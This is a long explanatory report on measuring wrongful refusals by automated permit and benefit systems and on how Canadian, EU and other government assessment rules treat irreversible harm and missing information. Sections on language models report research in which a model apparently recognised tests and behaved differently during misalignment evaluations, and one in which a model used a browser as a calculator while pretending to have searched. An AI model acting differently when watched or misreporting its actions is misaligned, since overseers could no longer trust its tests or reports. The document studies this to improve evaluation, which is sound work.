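System B looks safer under the uniform prior and system A under Jeffreys'. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions like these. It also warns against basing a decision on the upper bound as a precaution. An agency that compared a new system's upper bound with its officials' average error rate might reject the system even if it made fewer mistakes than the officials.

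The paper recommends using whatever the agency knows. If the previous version made one mix-up in 10,000 renewals, combining that record with the 3,000 clean tests gives an estimate of one in 13,000, or about four mix-ups a year. This estimate is much more precise, but it relies on the new version being like the old one.

Few assessors can describe their beliefs as a complete probability distribution, but they may be able to make one statement, such as "there is an even chance that mix-ups happen in at most one renewal in 100,000". *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from such a partial statement. The assessor considers every prior that fits the statement, updates each one with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

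Suppose the agency wants to claim that the mix-up rate is no higher than 0.1%. The worst prior that fits the statement puts half the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and the other half just above 0.1%. The chance that a test on 3,000 renewals finds no mix-ups is 97% in the first case and 5% in the second. The agency can therefore be 95% sure of its claim, since 0.97/(0.97 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If the agency wants to claim at most one expected mix-up a year (one in 50,000 renewals), the worst prior puts the other half of the probability just above that rate. A clean test would have a 94% chance even if the true rate were just above the limit, so it raises the agency's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 51%. The agency would need about 294,000 clean tests to reach 95%.

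This method keeps the agency's choice of prior from distorting the estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong if the starting statement is false. Experiments are needed to test how well people judge such odds. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, which removes one of the less realistic assumptions.

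### The limits of testing

Engineers reached the limits of this approach decades ago with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

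Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian inference. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same time again. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of another billion. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can expect a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before testing.

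By the same rule, a permit system that has passed 3,000 tests without an error has a 3,000/53,000 chance, or about 6%, of processing a year's 50,000 renewals without one. After 150,000 error-free tests, the chance is 75%.

A permit agency's system doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, however. Littlewood and Strigini mention that human surgeons fail often enough for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk. If officials mix up one file in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 tests without an error to be confident that the system is no worse than they are. This is expensive but possible. The impossibility results apply when an agency promises that it will almost never deport the wrong person and uses testing to prove it.

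*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software. The standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### One system, three base rates

For wrongful refusals, which are common enough to measure, the main uncertainty is often the base rate. If the permit system stays the same and only the applicants change, a refusal means something very different:

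| Base rate | Refused and ineligible | Refused but eligible | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95 | 998 | 9% |
| 2% | 950 | 980 | 49% |
| 10% | 4,750 | 900 | 84% |

A supplier who tested the system in a country where 10% of applicants are ineligible could truthfully advertise that five out of six refusals are correct. If an agency used the same system where only 0.2% of applicants are ineligible, it would get ten wrong refusals for every correct one.

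When a condition is very rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can greatly change the share of positive results that are correct. *The First Positive* discusses a test for a condition that one person in 250,000 has. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct. If it gives one for every 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% are. Testing 13,000 healthy people without a false positive can't distinguish these cases, since by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as three in 13,000. Missing some true cases has little effect on the share, which falls only to 4.5% if the test also misses 10% of them.

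### Recovering the base rate

An agency can't observe the base rate directly, but it can count refusals. With *b*, *s* and *f* standing as before for the base rate and the shares of ineligible and eligible applicants whom the system refuses, the overall refusal rate *r* is *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Solving for *b* gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen formula:

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

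The permit system refuses 1,930 of 50,000 applicants, or 3.86%. With *s* at 95% and *f* at 2%, the formula returns 0.0186/0.93, or 2%, which is the correct base rate. Epidemiologists usually write the formula in terms of *specificity*, the share of eligible applicants whom the system does not refuse, which here is 98%.

If the specificity is really 97%, the same 1,930 refusals imply a base rate of 0.9%, and about 1,490 of them (77% instead of 51%) would be wrong. At a specificity of 96%, the formula gives a negative base rate, so the agency can tell that one of its figures is wrong.

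An ordinary test can easily be off by one percentage point. If the agency tests the system on 1,000 people it knows to be eligible, and the system refuses 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The base rate could then be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.8%. A larger test would narrow this range, but only if the people in it resemble the applicants. Files whose eligibility is already certain tend to be tidy, and a system that works well on tidy files will look more specific than it is.

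A change in the refusal rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose the rate rises from 3.86% to 4.8% over a year. The share of ineligible applicants may have risen from 2% to 3%, or the system may have started wrongly refusing 3% of eligible applicants instead of 2%. Both produce almost the same number of refusals. A manager who believes the first explanation when the second is true will think the system is catching more ineligible applicants, while nearly 500 more eligible applicants lose their permits.

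### What appeals reveal

To tell these explanations apart, the agency has to find out which refusals were wrong, but a refusal can prevent anyone from observing the right answer. The resulting gap in knowledge is called *selective labels*. For example, a refused applicant may leave the country without ever sending the payslip that would have proved her eligible. If the agency later retrains its system on past decisions, it may label her ineligible and teach the system to refuse people like her.

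Appeals provide some of the missing information. Suppose 20% of the 1,930 refused applicants appeal and 60% of them win. If the outcomes of these 386 appeals are correct, about 232 of the refusals were wrong and 154 were right. The other 1,544 refusals were not appealed, so their error rate is unknown. The overall share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 92%, if all of them were wrong.

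An agency could truthfully report either end of this range. It could say that appeals have overturned only 12% of its refusals, while a campaign group could say that most people who appeal win. But the group couldn't infer that most of the people who didn't appeal would also have won. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower than 60%. Or the people with the strongest cases may never have received the notice, in which case the true share could be higher.

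The appeal outcomes may also be wrong. A tribunal can reject an eligible applicant who lacks papers, or accept an ineligible one whose papers are forged. But even if 10% of the wins and 10% of the losses are mistaken, the range is still 12% to 92% after rounding, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the people who did not appeal.

A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence of a low error rate when the decision is a removal. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report having had no burglaries with one where only 10% do. The reports are good evidence that burglary is rare in the first city, but not in the second. If a wrongly deported permit holder has a 10% chance of finding a lawyer and getting the agency's attention, five wrongful removals a year will produce no complaints in 59% of years.

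### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

The agency can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of 200 of the 1,544 unappealed refusals. Experienced officials reopen each file, contact the applicant and the employer, and decide whether the person was eligible. If they find that 97 of the 200 refusals were wrong (48.5%), the 95% confidence interval for all unappealed refusals is about 42% to 55%. Adding the 232 successful appeals gives a share of wrongful refusals between 45% and 56%, instead of between 12% and 92%. Even a sample of 50 files, with 24 refusals found wrong, would narrow the range to between 39% and 61%.

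The selection has to be random. A manager who picks the files might choose the ones that are quick to check, and those probably contain fewer mistakes. The auditors should also not see the system's reasons until they have reached their own view, or they may simply agree with it.

Auditors won't be able to find some applicants. If they can't trace 40 of the 200 people, and 78 of the remaining 160 refusals were wrong, the agency shouldn't assume that the missing 40 are similar. They may have moved house, like the woman in the undelivered notice scenario, and lost their permits for that reason. Counting all 40 refusals first as right and then as wrong widens the overall range to between 38% and 65%, which is still a far better estimate than appeals alone can provide.

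An audit works much less well for approvals. The permit system misses 50 ineligible applicants among 48,070 approvals, or about one in 960. A random audit of 200 approvals would find none of them four times out of five, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 720 missed cases. The agency could learn more by sampling more heavily from the approvals with the lowest confidence scores, as long as it weights the results to correct for each file's chance of selection.

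When a child protection agency takes a child into care, nobody can find out later, even with an audit, what would have happened at home. A bank with the same problem can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would have refused and see who repays. The agency can't leave randomly chosen children in homes it believes to be dangerous, so part of its error rate will stay unknown.

If auditors check a refusal a year later, they learn something about the error rate, but the applicant may already have been removed. The agency could instead draw the sample on the day of the refusal and suspend removal for the people in it. This gives the same estimate and lets the agency correct wrongful refusals in the sample before those applicants are removed.

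### Which group an applicant belongs to

All these calculations give rates for a group, but the agency has to apply them to one person. The group whose rate it uses is called the *reference class*. Each person belongs to many possible reference classes, whose rates can differ widely.

Suppose 0.5% of nurses who apply are ineligible, but 8% of applicants employed by temporary agencies are. If the permit system refuses a nurse who works through such an agency, the chance that the refusal is right is 19% using the rate for nurses and 81% using the rate for temporary workers, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

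Nurses who work through employment agencies are the closest match, but the permit agency may have seen only 12 of them, all eligible. The rule of three is inaccurate with so few cases. The exact upper bound on their base rate of ineligibility is 22%, which is compatible with both of the other figures. Narrower groups fit the person better but provide less data, and there is no general formula for how narrow the group should be. A statistician can use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones, but must choose which larger groups are similar.

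An agency faces the same difficulty when it predicts the error rate of a new system from older ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the sample of older products may be too small, or the new product may not belong with them. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Even if the systems are clearly similar, a short record of success is weak evidence. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer with a uniform prior should give the next attempt an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If a supplier's five previous systems all met their safety targets, that observer should still give the sixth a one in seven chance of failing to meet them.

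Choosing a class is partly a matter of judgement, so an agency could pick the one that gives the answer it wants. It can guard against this by choosing its classes before it sees the results and by working out the decision under each plausible one. If the 95.2% threshold for refusals applies, neither 19% nor 81% is high enough to refuse the nurse.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

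Testers can learn about a language model's errors before they happen. The model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester can run one case file thousands of times and measure how close the model comes to producing an error.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make forecasts for far more questions than they test. They estimate the probability that the model gives a particular bad answer to each question, then look at how the ten highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability often follows a power law, which they can extend to larger numbers of questions.

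Suppose the permit agency uses a language model to summarise files, and worries that the model will invent a job duty, as happened to Kémy Adé. The agency tests each of 1,000 files many times. The worst file in a typical hundred produces an invented duty once in 10,000 runs (10⁻⁴), and the worst in the thousand does so once in 1,000 runs (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of files, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 files and 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 files would then produce an invented duty about once in 49 runs.

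Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts mainly by asking models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that accurate, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

A margin of a factor of ten may be good enough to warn a developer, but it is wide for an agency with a limit on wrongful removals. The agency also runs each file only once, so it cares less about the worst file than about the chance of an error in any of the files. The researchers' forecasts of that chance from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

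Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the individual probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives bad answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular bad answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. With this method they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Without it, they would need 10 to 20 times as many.

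Testing a model with only one answer per request can also be misleading. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each request once. After 10,000 answers per request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A permit agency's estimate for one wording of a cover letter may therefore not apply when the next applicant says the same thing differently.

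This method requires access to the model's internals, which an agency usually lacks if it rents the model from a supplier. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests a way to estimate rare behaviour without that access on 12 models, but the behaviour it measured was excessive use of computing resources. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that testers can forecast their worst cases more accurately from a small set of tasks.

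All these methods require someone to name the error first. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability of encountering a type of error that nobody has thought of. The tester divides the number of error types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If six types of error each occur exactly once in 3,000 test renewals, the chance that the next renewal shows an unseen type is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, the agency should expect about 100 errors a year of types that its tests never found.

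*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new type of failure. The bound remains valid however often the tester looks at the results and whenever testing stops. On a public set of AI agent activity records, it was substantially tighter than bounds based on Good-Turing. Language models labeled the failures using a fixed list of types, so an error that the list doesn't distinguish would not count as new.

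### Errors that come together

An agency might hope to avoid this testing by having a second AI model check every refusal. If each model wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse only 0.04%, which would reduce wrongful refusals from 980 to about 20.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they all occur among the 5% of eligible applicants whose employers submit confusing filings, and each model wrongly refuses 40% of those applicants. Each model still has an overall error rate of 2%, but both will refuse the same 392 people, 16% of the difficult group. This can happen even if different companies built the models and neither copied from the other. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in ordinary software, where one program's failure suggests that the input was difficult and that another program will fail on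 it too.

Butler and Finelli explain why an engineer can't simply assume that programs fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and a majority vote decides, independent failures would produce a wrong result about three times in a trillion runs. But showing that the failures are independent at that level would require measuring how often two programs fail together, which takes as much testing as the vote was supposed to save. At a permit agency, failure rates are high enough to measure, so running both models on a few thousand known files would quickly show whether they refuse the same people.

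The rule of three also gives too low an upper bound when errors occur in clusters. If the 3,000 test renewals come from 60 employers, and the format of an employer's filings determines whether the system misreads them, the agency has tested only 60 independent cases. The upper bound is then about 5%, not 0.1%. Bounds for an AI agent that handles a renewal in many steps require further assumptions about how one step affects the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates bounds for such agents and warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

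### When the applicants change

A test on last year's files applies to next year only if the applicants are similar. Suppose a new visa category opens, and 5% of eligible applicants now hold a type of contract that was absent from the tests. If the system wrongly refuses 30% of them, it will make about 1,670 wrongful refusals instead of 980. The original test correctly measured the error rate, but for a different population. A larger test on the same files would have made the agency more confident in its estimate without correcting it.

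In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well past use predicts future errors. They took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies as a forecast. A permit agency could do the same by running a new version of its system on recent renewals without acting on the output.

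Among the kinds of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the right direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 instead of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations).

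Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the test and live environments, not from changes in what users asked. An agency may therefore get a poor forecast even from representative files if, for example, the test system reads clean copies of documents while the live one reads scans. Forecasts were also less accurate with older data. They were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ones.

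### When the system recognises a test

A model that can detect a test may behave better during it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It seemed to identify the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

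These figures measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it then behaves differently. Other results come closer to measuring that. In tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour, the model's reasoning mentioned such a test in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. This reasoning also appeared to affect its decisions more often than in the simulations based on real conversations. The study did not test a system that decides permits, but an agency that invents tidy applicants with round-number salaries would give its system similar clues that it is being tested.

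Using real files helps make a test harder for the system to recognize. In the simulations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. The agency would have to leave the scans, misspellings and gaps from missing pages as they are, and submit the files at the usual pace.

Kaur points out that if a model behaves in a particular way whenever it detects a test, this limits what any number of test results can reveal. Three hundred thousand error-free tests would then show only how the system treats applicants it classifies as fictional. A random audit of live refusals avoids this problem because the system has already made its decision before anyone selects the file.

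## How government assessment forms treat irreversibility and missing information

Governments usually want an AI system assessed before it starts refusing people, when the agency has no real refusals to audit and knows least about the system's errors. Several have written questionnaires for this purpose. Canada's is the easiest to examine because the federal government publishes the questions, the points and the completed forms.

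### How the Canadian form adds up

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they let an automated system make or support decisions about people. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
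|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) up to 100%.

The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. A system that got all 52 points on these questions and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. No real system has that profile, because any system that reads personal files also gets points for data. But a system with no points for data could get at most 114 points, or 67%, so it could never reach Level IV, however much harm it did.

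Safeguards can lower the level. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that gets at least 80% of these points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score, and one that gets fewer deducts nothing.

Suppose the permit system has a risk score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 safeguard points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. Any score from 86 to 99 would also drop from Level III to Level II. An official has to make the final decision at Level III, but the system may decide alone at Level II. One extra safeguard point, perhaps for better records of software changes, could therefore let the agency send out all 1,930 refusals a year without an official deciding any of them, even though 980 are wrong.

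An earlier version of the form gave two points for a process to challenge decisions and two for a record of all the system's decisions, so both counted equally toward the deduction. Rewarding the challenge process makes sense because it can reduce harm by stopping a wrongful removal, but the record mostly helps investigators find out afterwards what went wrong.

### What an irreversible harm adds to the score

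IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that Canada's immigration department uses to sort work permit applications. The tools follow rules that staff wrote and don't use machine learning. They can find a routine applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers make every final decision. The department rated the impacts of the decision as "Reversible", which added one point to the score. The total of 52 points put the tools in Level II.

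The department explained that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court, and that it approves many people it once refused. These remedies can restore a permit but not a job that the applicant lost in the meantime. The department's other reason, that the tools never refuse anyone, is stronger because it means they can't directly cause a wrongful refusal. They could still harm people through delay if they wrongly class an application as complex and it waits longer for an officer.

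The department also answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, for four points, and that the impact on applicants' rights, health and economic interests would be little to none, for one point each. These answers can all be right, because the first concerns the permit decision and the others concern the tools, but the total of 52 doesn't show this difference.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a machine-learning model for employment insurance. When new information arrives about an old claim, the model predicts whether recalculating the benefit would raise it, lower it or leave it the same. Staff can then close the claims where the benefit is predicted to stay the same. The department rated the effects of the decision as "Reversible". The model scored 30 points and was rated Level I, so no outside expert had to review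 it.

The department justified calling the impacts reversible and brief by writing that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. This has nothing to do with reversibility, and the department used the same paragraph to explain the impact on rights and on dignity. The answer may still be correct, because the model deals with terminated or dormant claims and underpaid claimants can receive arrears, but somebody first has to notice the underpayment. Officials check a random sample of the claims that the model expects to stay the same, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but few claimants will ask if they don't suspect an error.

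The department described the worst case as the model labeling a claim "no change" when it deserves a higher benefit. It gave the model's accuracy on "no change" claims as 90%. That could mean that the model identifies 90% of unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" really are unchanged. On the second reading, closing 100,000 claims with that label would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit rate. The questionnaire did not require the department to specify which it meant, or to give an error rate at all.

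Adding up the points by area shows where each score came from:

| Area | Work permit tools | Employment insurance model |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 2 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 9 |
| Data | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 52 | 30 |

In both cases, the data questions contributed more points than the impact questions. Both systems got four points for using data from several sources and another four for connecting to other IT systems. No answer in either form got more than four points.

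If "irreversible" is also worth four points, it adds only three more than "reversible", which is under 2% of the current maximum. With that answer, the work permit tools would have stayed in Level II. The insurance model would have gone from 30 to 33 of the 126 points on the older form, or from 24% to 26%, which is just enough for Level II. Answering "irreversible" can therefore raise the level of a system already close to a boundary, but it doesn't change the level of most others.

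The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the secretariat's staff set these weights by judging each question's significance relative to the others. Personal data deserves attention, since a wrong address from another database can start a chain of events that ends in deportation. But the points for connecting databases and for irreversible harm are added together, so a low score on one can offset a high score on the other, as also happens with the risk priority number.

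### Level descriptions and level scores

The levels matter because of the rules attached to them. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described and regulated them as follows:

| Level | Typical impacts | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
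| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human only | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human only | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The percentage alone determines a system's level, although this table might lead a reader to expect irreversible decisions to be in Level IV. A system whose decisions caused irreversible harm would be in Level II if it had 40% of the points, and the department could let it decide alone.

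The phrase "irreversible and perpetual" is also a problem because some harms are only one of the two. If a child spends three years in care by mistake and then goes home, the harm is irreversible but not perpetual, so a department could reasonably say that the Level IV description doesn't fit.

An older Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guide to the form named reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The current guide says that levels "also vary" with these criteria, the system's context and the risks of its data. This wording describes the scoring more accurately and no longer suggests that irreversibility determines the level.

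Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The consultation draft was published in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It kept the "irreversible and perpetual" description of Level IV and the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that humans must review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. The current guide confirms that human involvement still increases with the level.

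Other changes in the draft matter more for risk assessment. The 2023 directive required departments to test for unintended bias and other unfair effects, and the draft added accuracy. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which officials overrode the system, then use these records to correct problems. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". The draft set no deadline, although timeliness is essential if the agency might deport the applicant. A senior official would have to approve each completed assessment, and the government adopted this requirement, according to the current guide.

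The secretariat also considered bans, and its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed examples of unacceptable uses, including policing action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. Some of the proposed principles referred to serious negative impacts on people, but none of the examples depended on whether a harm could be undone. Under the directive's levels, a system is not prohibited just because its effects are irreversible. Even at Level IV, a system may prepare a deportation decision if the Treasury Board approves the system and a human makes the final decision.

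The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a department can't avoid the assessment form by calling its system advisory. The department can still use an official's involvement to argue for less severe answers to the questions about impact.

### Unknown answers get the lowest score

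The guide tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave the same instruction in the older guide. A department that has never investigated whether its mistakes can be undone therefore gets the same score as one with evidence that they can be.

Suppose the permit system would score 95 points if the agency could answer every question correctly. The agency doesn't know the answers to five questions whose true answers are worth four points each, so it chooses one-point options. The score falls by 15 points to 80, which is 47% and Level II. The missing information lowers the level as much as the safeguards did, even though the agency has introduced no safeguards in this case.

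If the department selects "Reversible" because it doesn't know the answer, readers of the published form can't distinguish this from a considered judgement unless the department discloses it in the written explanation. A researcher who compares a hundred completed forms can't count how many of their low scores come from missing information.

Departments complete the form twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they should have more answers. They must also review it on a schedule and be ready to show evidence on request. These steps help when the missing information is about design, such as which databases the system will use. They help less with rare errors, because a department can finish building the system and still not know how often it will cause a wrongful removal.

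Assessors following the Australian procedure do the opposite and pick the higher rating when in doubt. This protects applicants better and gives agencies a reason to investigate, but an agency can avoid the higher rating by presenting a guess as fact. A separate "unknown" answer, worth as many points as the worst answer and visible on the published form, would keep that incentive and show outsiders where information is missing. An agency could still guess, but it would have to record the guess under its own name.

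### Instruments without a total score

Most of the other official instruments don't add up points. These include HUDERIA, a method that the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in 2024; the Dutch government's *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022); memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office sent to US federal agencies in April 2025; and the European Union's AI Act.

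| Instrument | Role of irreversibility | How assessors enter an unknown probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian form | Adds a few points | As the lowest-scoring answer |
| HUDERIA | One of four factors for each harm | As a judgement, without a default value |
| Dutch form | Can make an infringement more serious | In words, during a discussion |
| M-25-21 | No separate role | Through tests and a written assessment |
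| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Supports adding a use to the high-risk list | No fixed rule |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Part of severity at most | As the provider's own estimate |
| AI Act, Article 27 | No separate role | In words, as a description of the risk |

None of them sets a minimum rating for irreversible harm or forbids automation because of it.

HUDERIA comes closest to treating irreversibility adequately. The assessor considers a harm's scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and probability. The first three closely follow the United Nations' guiding principles for business and human rights, which also advise companies to deal first with harms that delay would make irremediable. Under that advice, the permit agency would deal with the overlooked appeal before the late card, which tied in its failure mode and effects analysis,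 because it can still send the card next week but can't call back the plane. However, HUDERIA is guidance without legal force, and its method sets no weight for reversibility, so two assessors could judge all four factors identically and still disagree about whether to launch.

The Dutch form guides a four-part discussion of why an agency wants an algorithm, what goes into it, how the agency will use the results and which fundamental rights it affects. Where an answer suggests a serious risk, the form marks this in red print. The team then weighs how serious the infringement is against what the algorithm is supposed to achieve. A team that doesn't know how often the permit system will wrongly refuse people can write that down, so the gap stays visible. However, two long discussions are harder to compare than two scores, such as 30 points and 52.

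The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, a proposal from an independent non-profit organisation, focus more on who takes part in an assessment than on how to score it. For high-risk systems, independent experts would review the agency's assessment and the public could comment on it. Like the other instruments, the rules don't reserve irreversible decisions for humans. They also have no rule for scoring missing information, but expert review could still help with it, because an outside expert has less reason than the agency to leave an awkward question unanswered.

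M-25-21 classifies an AI use as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For these uses, the agency must follow minimum practices that include testing before launch, a written impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and suitable human oversight. A named official must also accept the remaining risk. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

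The permit system would probably count as high-impact whether or not its refusals could be undone, and so would a system for student loans. One advantage is that the agency can't escape the rules by describing deportation as reversible, but the memorandum also gives no reason to treat deportation more strictly than a loan decision. A low estimated probability of error doesn't exempt a system either, since the definition depends on what the output is for, not how often it is wrong.

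### The AI Act's separate tests

Article 7(2) of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list. One criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the system's outcome. Outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. The definition of risk in Article 3(2), which some lawyers read as putting severity first, doesn't mention reversibility.

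Article 7(2) sets a much stricter test than the Canadian immigration department applied when it pointed to the right to reapply. An agency couldn't call a wrongful refusal easily reversible just because a court might annul it, if the refusal had already damaged the applicant's fundamental rights. But the criterion applies only when the Commission changes the list of high-risk systems. That list already includes AI systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, so the permit system would normally be high-risk without anyone assessing reversibility.

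Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a decision threshold. But the Act doesn't specify a figure, so one provider could accept one wrongful removal in 10,000 renewals while another accepts only one in a million. It also doesn't specify what the provider must do if the tests can't distinguish between these rates.

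Before first using a high-risk AI system, public bodies covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must describe who could be affected, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs. For a wrongly refused benefit, the agency can plan to pay it late. It would have much less to write about remedying a wrongful deportation, and noticing this might prompt a careful assessor to look for ways to prevent the deportation instead.

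None of these duties is in force yet for the permit system. An amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Until then, European agencies have to rely mainly on data protection law, national law and their own judgement.

### Legal limits that apply whatever the score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automation without using scores. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), summarises it as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The most important exception for public bodies is that a national or European law may authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. A government that wanted the permit system to refuse people without human involvement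 could therefore ask its parliament to pass such a law.

The restriction also applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so if an official clicks "accept" on every refusal, the agency can claim that a human made the decision. The AEPD recommends examining whether the person has the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence to take part in the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions".

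To test this definition, an agency would have to audit the refusals that officials confirmed. The permit system proposes 1,930 refusals a year, of which 51% are wrong. If officials review them all and 51% of those they confirm are still wrong, their involvement hasn't improved the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant credit. The same reasoning could apply to a permit system whose proposals officials almost always follow, though a court would have to examine how the officials work in practice.

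*When is a decision automated* argues that an automated system can lead to rights violations even when officials make the final decision, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A rule about who makes the final decision therefore doesn't address this kind of harm. Yet governments respond to concerns about rights by saying that the tool doesn't make the final decision, as the UK did over an algorithm for sorting visa applications.

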